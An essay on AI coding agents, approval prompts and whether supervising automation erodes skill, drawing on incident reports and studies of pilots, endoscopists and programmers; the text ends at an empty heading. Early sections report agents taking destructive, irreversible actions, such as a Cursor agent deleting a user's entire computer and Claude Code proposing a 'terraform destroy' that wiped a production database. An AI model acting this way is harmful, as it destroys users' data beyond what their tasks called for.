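In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing a database in February 2026, even though he teaches Terraform, the program that deleted it. Terraform creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description, and records what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev had left his state file on an old computer, so on the new one Terraform had no record of his course platform and began building everything again.

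He noticed that Claude Code was creating far too many resources, stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across. He didn't notice Claude Code unpack it into the working folder. Claude Code then proposed running `terraform destroy`, since this would be simpler than removing the duplicates. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. But `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the live platform. Two and a half years of students' homework and projects disappeared, along with the automatic backups.

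In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had turned off permission prompts, so he agreed to the command in conversation instead of approving it in a prompt. A prompt would probably not have stopped him, because it would have shown `terraform destroy`, a command he understood well and had already decided was sensible. Before the old state file arrived, the same command would have removed only the duplicates.

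Terraform's own prompt is more useful because, before destroying anything, it normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. If he had seen his production database on the list, he might have foreseen the loss.

The user could refuse a step, and earlier that evening he had stopped the agent when it built too much. He couldn't repair the damage himself. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later, after he had bought a more expensive support plan. He was able to replace the agent, and now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

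Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The trouble did begin there, but Grigorev also blames his reliance on the agent. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the command. He had the skill to see the danger, but he had lost track of what was in the folder because he hadn't done the previous steps himself. But Claude Code had also sensibly advised him to keep the new project separate from the old platform, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

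People also approve harmful commands with the prompts switched on. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs, recounts a bug report that Mike Wolak filed in October 2025. Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the top of the file system, and Wolak lost every file his account owned. According to Docker, he approved a command without a warning that it would expand into something destructive. Before a terminal runs a command, it replaces abbreviations and variables with full names and locations, so a short command can reach much further than it appears to. Wolak could have refused, but only if he had foreseen the expansion. (Docker has an interest in showing that prompts fail.)

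### Can delegation give people more control?

People who like working with agents could object that these cases concern control over individual steps. Many users care more about results, and an agent can give them new control over those. Grigorev doesn't want to go back to doing everything by hand, and told Rootly that AI tools now let him build a website's interface, the program behind it and the servers it runs on. Krebs on Security describes a developer who told an agent to build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. Someone who could never have written the commands for such a project doesn't lose control over them by using an agent. People also hire builders and accountants to do work they couldn't do themselves, and few people would say this leaves them powerless.

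Suppose a baker who has never used a terminal asks an agent to build a website for cake orders. The site works, and she has more control over her shop than before because she can change the prices or add a Christmas menu in minutes without waiting for a developer. A few months later the order form breaks, and the agent asks to run a command that it describes as "Reset the database and fix the form". She can refuse, but she can't tell whether she should. If she approves the command and the orders disappear, she won't know whether a backup exists or how to restore it. She could replace the agent with a developer, who would first have to work out how the site was built.

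Adversa AI, a security company, reports a real case that is similar in some ways. A program manager had been using the code editor Cursor for personal projects since March 2025. That June he asked its agent to move a project from one web framework to another, with approvals turned off. The agent failed to delete some old files and then deleted everything on his computer, including Cursor itself. He recovered only part of what he lost. Approval prompts would have given him a chance to refuse, but he would still have had to recognise the dangerous deletion.

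The agent may still be worth using for the baker. If each task she gives it saves her three hours, and one task in 500 destroys the site, which takes 200 hours to rebuild, she loses an average of 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 hours per task, far less than she saves. But this assumes that she can rebuild what she loses. Now that she has the site, one click could delete the only record of her customers' orders, which wasn't possible before. She couldn't recover that record however long she worked, and some of the harm would fall on people who never chose to use an agent.

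A hired developer would make the baker safer even if she never learned any commands, because he could keep backups and repair the site. She can keep control without skill if she can reach someone who can undo a mistake. Grigorev knew Terraform well, but he couldn't be sure of undoing a mistake because he had no independent copy of his data. The baker would gain more from a nightly copy of her orders that she knows how to restore than from another prompt about a database reset.

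## Does supervising a machine erode the skill of the supervisor?

The baker can get by without technical skill if someone else can repair her site. Many people who approve an agent's commands have nobody standing by and depend on their own judgement. The deskilling argument is that supervising an agent wears that judgement away:

1. People keep a skill only by practising it.
2. Supervising a machine gives less practice than doing the work by hand.
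3. Noticing and correcting the machine's rare failures takes the same skill as doing the work.
4. Therefore, supervising a machine gradually removes the skill that supervising it requires.

The user needs skill to supervise, but supervising erodes her skill. Although this process is circular, the argument for it isn't, because none of its premises assumes the conclusion.

How far a supervisor's skill falls depends on how much practice supervision gives. As an invented example, suppose an administrator has 100 points of skill and loses 5% of it each month. Writing every command herself restores 5 points a month, so she stays at 100. Then an agent takes over 80% of the commands. If she approves those without reading them, she regains only 1 point a month, and her skill sinks towards 20, where the 5% loss is also 1 point. If she reads them closely, and close reading gives half as much practice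 as writing, she regains 3 points a month, 1 from writing and 2 from reading, and her skill levels off at 60. Two people with the same agent could therefore end up with very different levels of skill.

Her skill would fall below those levels if she also read fewer commands as she got worse at judging them, but that isn't one of the premises.

### Bainbridge's operators

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where a computer kept the process steady and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a plant because they thought operators were unreliable, but they left those same operators to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

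Taking over from the machine is harder than normal operation because something has usually gone wrong by then. Bainbridge argued that the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment, but that his skill may have declined over months of watching. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a long time may perform like the beginner. He also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy adjustment.

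The loss of skill can go unnoticed in the first generation of supervisors. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. Better automation makes this worse because operators get regular practice from frequent alarms. The most reliable plants may therefore need to spend the most on training. Similarly, a user who stays in practice by reviewing an agent that gets one command in five wrong would lose that practice with an agent that errs once in a thousand.

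All three premises are empirical, and Bainbridge's short paper doesn't settle them. She drew on research about memory and process control but reported no measurements of operators before and after automation. The premise that supervision gives less practice is obviously true of typing, since the agent does it, but less obviously true of judgement, because a careful supervisor could work out each step herself before looking at the machine's. The premise that supervising takes the same skill as doing the work is the easiest to doubt, since an editor can spot a clumsy sentence in a novel she could never have written.

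### Writing a command and recognising one

A user who wants to know what is filling her disk could type `du -sh * | sort -h`, where `du` measures each item and `sort` puts the sizes in order. She has to recall both programs and their options to write that line herself, but if an agent writes it, she can approve it just because it looks familiar. It would look just as familiar with `sort -n`, which ignores the units and so treats a folder of 900 kilobytes as larger than one of 2 gigabytes.

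The effort of recall helps people remember. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes research on "desirable difficulties", such as retrieving an answer from memory and correcting one's own errors. These make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer. Bainbridge cited a related finding from industrial training, that teaching people to recognise known faults doesn't prepare them to deal with unknown ones or to choose a remedy.

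A user who leaves commands to an agent also loses most of the chances to learn from her own errors. If she types `sort -n` herself, she sees a tiny folder listed as the largest, wonders why, and finds out what the option does. If an agent makes the same mistake, it can read the output and correct the command before she notices. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) call what she misses incidental learning, the knowledge developers pick up as a by-product of solving problems. They argue that the gaps build up as "knowledge debt", but they have not yet worked out how to measure it.

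Fan summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues that measured performance and learning separately. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. One group used a tutor based on the language model GPT-4. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower in an exam taken without help. Another group used a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

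These students were still learning the material, so the trial concerns skill formation and provides little evidence about experts who stop practising. Results also vary between trials. In one by Contractor and Reyes, people with access to an assistant scored higher on a later test without it. Most of the gains were among those who had asked for explanations. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked may have been keener learners.

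People probably forget some things faster than others. A user who hasn't unpacked an archive for a year may forget which letters to type after `tar` but remember that unpacking can overwrite files. She can look up the letters, and because she remembers the risk, she knows to check for it. If she forgets only the letters, she can still review commands well.

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was. They had also become much worse at recognising abnormal situations, the skill a supervisor needs most.

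### Pilots without their automation

Automation does much of the work of flying an airliner. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what airline pilots can still do without it. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator and varied how much automation each could use.

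The pilots mostly kept their hand-eye skills. They left the assigned course in only 1 of 96 cases while flying by hand towards the airport, although 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids switched off. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual conditions.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Pilots normally program a route into a flight management computer, which follows it and shows the plane's position on a map. Casner and colleagues took the computer away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Fifteen could tune a beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum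 altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

Casner and colleagues also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced faults in the instruments. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off four times or more. The pilots noticed the problem, but many couldn't work out what it was or what to do about it.

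These results fit the deskilling argument, but they don't show that the pilots' skills declined. Nobody had tested the pilots before they spent years with automation, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying by hand. Unreliable airspeed is rare and confusing, so pilots of an earlier generation might have struggled with it too. The test was also harder than a normal flight in some respects, because most of the pilots didn't know the airport and the copilot had been told not to offer advice.

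Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but with 16 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. An easily distracted pilot might also have made more errors that day without having lost any skill.

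Practice didn't obviously help with the faults. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would fit Bainbridge's point about recognition training.

Other researchers have found a greater decline in manual skills. Casner and colleagues compare the "rustiness" they saw with an earlier study by Ebbatson and colleagues, and medical researchers have since cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation diminishes pilots' manual skills. The hand-eye skills in Casner and colleagues' study were therefore well preserved but had probably declined somewhat.

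### Endoscopists on days without AI

Medicine has a before-and-after comparison, which the 747 study lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

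In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and switched it off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without it in the three months after (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

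Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The centres also became busier in the same months, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no record of how long each inspection took. Rates also fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest, as you would expect if an unusually good period were followed by an ordinary one.

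The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, AI should have raised the Polish rate well above 28.4%, but the rate with AI was only 25.3%. Perhaps AI helps less in everyday practice than in trials, as some studies have found, or perhaps the doctors became less attentive even when they had it. But it may also be that the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the doctors were rushed whether or not they were using AI.

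Even if AI caused the whole drop, lack of practice explains it poorly. The endoscopists did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, only about 18% fewer than in the first, and that count excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out a gradual drift unrelated to AI, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas.

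They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That is closer to automation complacency that persists when the automation is off than to a loss of skill. Similarly, a user who is used to an automatic reviewer might read commands carelessly on a machine that doesn't have one. She might be as skilled as ever, and a reminder that nobody else is checking might help her more than a course in shell commands.

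In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings less pessimistically. They think doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skill lapse. They recommend regular practice with the AI turned off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

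### Later studies of endoscopists

A Norwegian study has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

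| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after AI than before it. Three of the experienced endoscopists improved and three declined.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A lapse in attention could fade this way, but doctors would have to relearn knowledge they had forgotten.

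But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so they could have missed a decline in detecting small growths. There is a hint of such a decline in the Polish figures, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed there. The less experienced doctors had also gained many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

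Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work either. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that doctors with high detection rates at the start even improved in examinations without AI. It also notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years with or without AI.

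The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out, however, that in the same data, examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It attributes this to AI drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's overall detection rate could hold steady while she missed more of the dangerous growths.

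Evidence on trainees is thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in just one study, the Polish one. That evidence is only suggestive, and it may reflect attention more than skill.

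### From the cockpit to the terminal

Writers have applied Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents, for example in the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*. The comparison is fair in two respects: an agent's dangerous commands are probably rare, and a user who delegates most of her work writes few commands by hand.

An administrator who supervises an AI agent is less protected against losing her skills than a pilot is. Airlines put their pilots through recurrent training, and according to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who hasn't flown for six months loses the right to fly on instruments. No regulator checks whether an administrator has recently restored a backup by hand before she lets an agent work on a server.

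A user reviewing an agent's commands usually has more time than a pilot with a false airspeed reading, because she can take as long as she likes to answer a permission prompt. Bainbridge saw less of a problem where operators can stop a process simply and cheaply, and thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. A user who has forgotten what an option does can read the manual before she answers, whereas an endoscopist can't look up a polyp she hasn't noticed. The user can also undo many mistakes, such as a bad edit to a file under version control. This weakens the claim that supervising a machine takes the same skill as doing its work. The extra time doesn't help, however, if she has turned the prompts off or doesn't realise there is anything to look up.

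A manual also doesn't help someone who has lost track of what is going on. The 747 pilots could tune a beacon, but many didn't know what to do next or where they were on the route. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had likewise lost track of what was in his folder. Bainbridge described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They did this because a person who takes over needs an up-to-date picture of the process, and building one takes time. A user who has let an agent work alone for an hour doesn't have that picture either, even if it is her first day with the agent and her skills are intact.

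Some of what people call deskilling is a loss of comprehension, which starts as soon as the user stops following the agent's work. Someone who sees an expert approve a disastrous command can't tell whether the expert had lost skill or had lost track of the work. Extra training would do little for an expert who hadn't kept up with the agent.

Supervising an agent can also teach people things. A user who has typed the same dozen commands for ten years may see an agent use fifty others in a week, and she can ask it what each one does. Pilots can't learn from an autopilot this way. But the user has to stop and ask, and people who skim their prompts to save time probably won't ask often.

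The 747 pilots and the Polish endoscopists had all mastered their work before they began using automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-eye skills assumes thorough initial training and may not hold if airlines cut that training back. Many people now have an agent in the terminal the first time they open one. Like the later operators Bainbridge worried about, they lack years of manual experience, so studies of experts can't show how well they will learn to judge a command.

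## What do studies of programmers show?

Experiments on programmers have mostly tested whether people learn something new with AI's help and whether they understand code they have just written with it. Researchers have found worse learning and worse understanding, but neither finding shows that people lose skills they already had.

### A new library and a quiz

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a Python library that none of them had used before. The library, Trio, is for writing programs that do several things at once, such as keeping a clock running on the screen while waiting for a website to respond. The participants wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been programming for seven years or longer.

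Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half of them, 26 people, could also use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had access to their code and could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz about Trio, without using AI.

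The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person who worked with it about 70% of the time. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010). But the groups were small, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there, but the result does not favour the company's product.

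The quiz tested skills that a reviewer needs. Shen and Tamkin asked participants to find bugs, say what a piece of code does and explain Trio's main ideas. They left out questions about writing code, because anyone who forgets the syntax can ask an AI or search the web. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code-reading questions.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The median was three, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors were mistyped names, but others taught them how Trio works. For example, some Trio functions run only if the programmer writes `await` in front of them. A programmer who leaves it out gets a warning that the function never ran and has to work out why. If an assistant puts `await` in the right place, the programmer avoids the error and may never learn the rule.

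This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin didn't control how many errors each person encountered. They did find that typing alone teaches little. In the AI group, nine people retyped the assistant's code by hand and nine pasted it, and their quiz scores didn't differ notably.

### Does working faster make up for it?

The AI group did not finish significantly faster (p = 0.391), but this result understates how much the assistant helped. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so how long they would have needed is unknown. Participants who pasted the assistant's code were also faster than those who retyped it. An agent would save users the retyping because it edits the files itself.

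Four participants had the assistant write all their code. They took 19.5 minutes on average, against 23 for the group without AI, but scored 39% on the quiz, against roughly 66%. A faster programmer could do more tasks and perhaps learn a little from each, but the time these participants saved would have allowed only about 18% more tasks (23 ÷ 19.5 = 1.18). To catch up, they would have had to do about 1.7 times as many and learn as much from each new task as from the first.

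Current agents may well be fast enough to allow 1.7 times as many tasks, but it is less likely that people would keep learning from tasks they had handed over. Another four participants asked a question or two during the first task and then left the second to the assistant. According to Shen and Tamkin, they did badly on the quiz largely because they hadn't mastered any of the ideas in the second task. If so, a programmer who delegates ten such tasks may learn little more than one who delegates two.

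### Six ways to use an assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six patterns in how people used the assistant. The table covers 24 of the 26 participants who had the assistant.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
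| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These averages don't prove that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

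But groups of two to seven people are too small to prove much, and the 86% comes from a group of two. Participants also chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who quickly grasps how Trio works can ask a precise question about it, while one who is lost may keep pasting in error messages until the code runs. So their understanding may have determined how they used AI, rather than the reverse. The people who relied on AI for debugging took the longest and scored the lowest, as you'd expect of people who found the tasks hard.

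To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign some people to ask and others not to. The trial of mathematics tutors by Bastani and colleagues came close to this, and the students whose tutor gave only hints showed no detectable loss. That makes the favourable reading of the table more believable, although the students were in high school and weren't programming.

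The first and fourth rows are a useful comparison for anyone who approves an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin point out that the two groups behaved almost identically until the code was finished. Both accepted what the assistant wrote, but only one then asked questions about it.

### Code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to impair learning even more than the chat assistant they had tested, because people who use agents have less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but they measured how well participants understood a particular program instead of their skill with a new library. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

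Both groups of students had AI help. One group used an agent that edited the code directly and let the student accept or reject the edits. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see the students' code and would give only a few lines of general syntax, so they had to write the game themselves. Any difference between the groups therefore comes more from who wrote the code than from the presence of AI.

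The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot group. They then answered questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it, and did much worse overall, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The gap varied by type of question.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
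| Which of two equivalent versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in choosing between two versions of the code that did the same thing. A student who had written one of them could recognise it from memory, while those who used the agent did only a little better than chance. This gap matters least for control, because a person can forget exactly how her code is written and still know what it does. The gap in knowing what a part of the code is for is more worrying, because a user who doesn't know this can't easily tell whether the agent should delete that part.

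The two groups were almost equal at predicting the effect of a change, which is close to what a user does when reviewing a command. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but that seems unlikely because the chatbot group found them harder than any other type. The study had so few students, though, that it could have missed a gap of 15 percentage points or more.

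The test may also have favoured the chatbot group because they had less to remember. They had built less, and their game logic averaged 83 lines, against 125 for the agent group. A language model wrote the questions to fit each student's program and left out requirements the student hadn't attempted. However, the difference remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how much of the game worked, and having more code to keep track of is a drawback of using an agent.

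### Adding to the game without the agent

Balepur and colleagues then took the agent away and gave everyone 20 minutes to extend their game using only the limited chatbot. Students had to add a reset button, colour the symbols and let a player win by taking all four corners. The agent group did about as well as the other group, which suggests that poor comprehension had not made them helpless.

According to Balepur and colleagues, two effects cancelled out. The agent group started from better code, which made it easier to extend, but understood it less well, which made it harder. Their statistical model puts numbers on this, in percentage points of accuracy on the new task:

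17.7 (better starting code) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8

Neither the 6.5 nor the total of 3.8 differs reliably from zero. The first two figures are also less certain than they look, because Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tool but not the quality of the code or the student's understanding. A talented student will tend both to understand her code and to extend it well. A 12-question multiple-choice quiz at the start allowed for some of this, but it can't measure everything that makes someone good at programming.

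If the explanation is right, the agent group managed because the agent had done good work. But a user usually needs to take over when the agent has done bad work, and then she understands the code poorly and the code isn't good enough to make up for that. The experiment didn't test this situation.

Students' understanding also varied with how they accepted the agent's edits. The seven who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who let changes through by sending the next request scored 62%. The first group already knew more about web programming, so the whole difference can't be attributed to reviewing. Their score was still below the average for students who had written their own code. Reviewing code may teach people something about it, but probably less than writing it.

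Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better games. In the agent group, beginners built games as good as the experts' but understood them less well, so an employer could not have told from the games alone which students could explain them.

Students who used the agent rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did, and across both groups the ratings matched the measured scores fairly well. Most students still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

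### Cheap hints and independent effort

Programming is so complicated that it is hard to tell which part of the work produces the learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles instead. Their 124 participants, who weren't selected as programmers, used five clues to put six objects in order. They solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without hints, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint gave the correct place of one object but deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

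Participants tended to improve with practice. The group without hints placed 1.95 more correct objects per minute in the last round than in the first. The gain was 1.66 for people who paid the higher price for hints and 1.32 for those who paid the lower price. We would expect this order if easy access to help weakens learning, but the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 is weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in the same direction, almost one time in ten.

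The clearest difference was in speed. In the last round, people who had had cheap hints were as accurate as those who had had none, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle rather than 92. The equivalent would be an agent user who can still work out what a command does but takes longer, which might not matter until she is in a hurry.

Wu and colleagues also found that, when hints were available, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for one improved more. The number of hints they asked for made no detectable difference. This fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table but has the same weakness, because people who enjoy puzzles may both work longer before asking and improve faster.

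AI may also make people less persistent. Wu and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Liu and colleagues on mathematics and reading comprehension, in which AI help improved performance at the time but reduced persistence and made later unaided work worse. Someone who gives up early can seem to have lost a skill when she has only become less persistent. If a command fails while the agent is unavailable, she might give up after one attempt, although she knows enough to fix it on the third.

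### Years of practice on Codeforces

All these experiments ended within a few hours. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users get a rating from their contest results, as chess players do. They can use AI freely in practice sessions.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces of it in the practice records. He reasoned that someone who submits AI-written solutions will solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. He combined these three signs into one score. Two elite contests prohibit AI and admit people through qualifying rounds, and Yao compared users who had appeared on their rosters with users who hadn't.

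Among users outside the elite contests, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, when the average gain was 300. This effect is small, since by the standard formula for such ratings, a player who is 18 points ahead would beat the other about 53% of the time. Elite contestants showed no reliable association. The gap between the groups was widest among people who entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021.

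In one of the elite contests, by contrast, the contestants from the Copilot generation whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI (67 contestants, p = 0.055). Yao suggests that people use AI either to replace practice or to support it. In his view, qualifying rounds keep out those who replace practice, so among those who get through, an AI-like pattern mostly means that AI is helping them learn.

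The data also fit other explanations. The practice records didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT was released, and the AI-like pattern was most pronounced on fairly difficult problems, not on the easy ones where AI was most likely to succeed. The score may therefore reflect a change in how people practise that has little to do with AI. Elite contestants may also have better coaching or stronger motivation.

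The difference between the groups is fragile too. Yao could compare only users who stayed active, and the elite contestants had dropped out at a higher rate than the others. When he relaxed the activity requirement, higher scores were associated with slower progress among the elite as well. He calls the difference "suggestive and attrition-bounded", meaning that the loss of users limits what anyone can conclude from it.

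Even on Yao's reading, the users weren't forgetting how to program. Ratings measure a person's standing relative to others, and the average user in the comparison gained 300 points. Yao uses "erosion" to describe a failure to develop skill rather than deskilling, which is the loss of skill a person already had.

### What programmers say about their own skills

People can feel that they are losing skills even when no test has measured a loss. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, nearly all of whom used AI several times a day. From a list of problems they had experienced, 64.2% chose a decline in skills or problem-solving, and the same share chose reduced understanding of AI-written code. However, 64.2% also said AI had "significantly" helped them learn new concepts or technologies.

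Each figure represents 88 of the 137 respondents, so at least 39 (88 + 88 − 137) reported both a decline in skills and significant learning. The two answers are compatible, because a developer who works with an agent may learn five new tools in a month while getting slower at writing the database queries she used to write every day.

The survey doesn't show how much anyone's skills had declined. Respondents picked the answer from a list, and some may have been thinking of their colleagues. Jahan and colleagues say that the answers don't establish measurable changes in ability.

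They also interviewed 20 of the respondents. Sixteen had found it hard to work out why AI had written code the way it did, and one said their "level of human thinking has dropped a lot". But 19 said they make sure they understand an unfamiliar task before delegating it, usually by asking AI to explain. If they do, they are following the approach associated with higher scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. However, the studies of permission prompts found that people overstate their own diligence.

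In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that their use of AI depended mainly on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". She avoided it for anything new because she wouldn't know whether the answer was right.

This rule is sensible for safety, and it also protects the learning of new skills, because a beginner who follows it does unfamiliar work herself. But she delegates the work she has already mastered, and without practice she could forget how to do it. She could then check less than before, so under the rule she should delegate less. She would have to notice the decline first, though, and Bastos and Ribeiro found that their interviewees tended to deny being dependent on AI.

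### Nobody has measured decay

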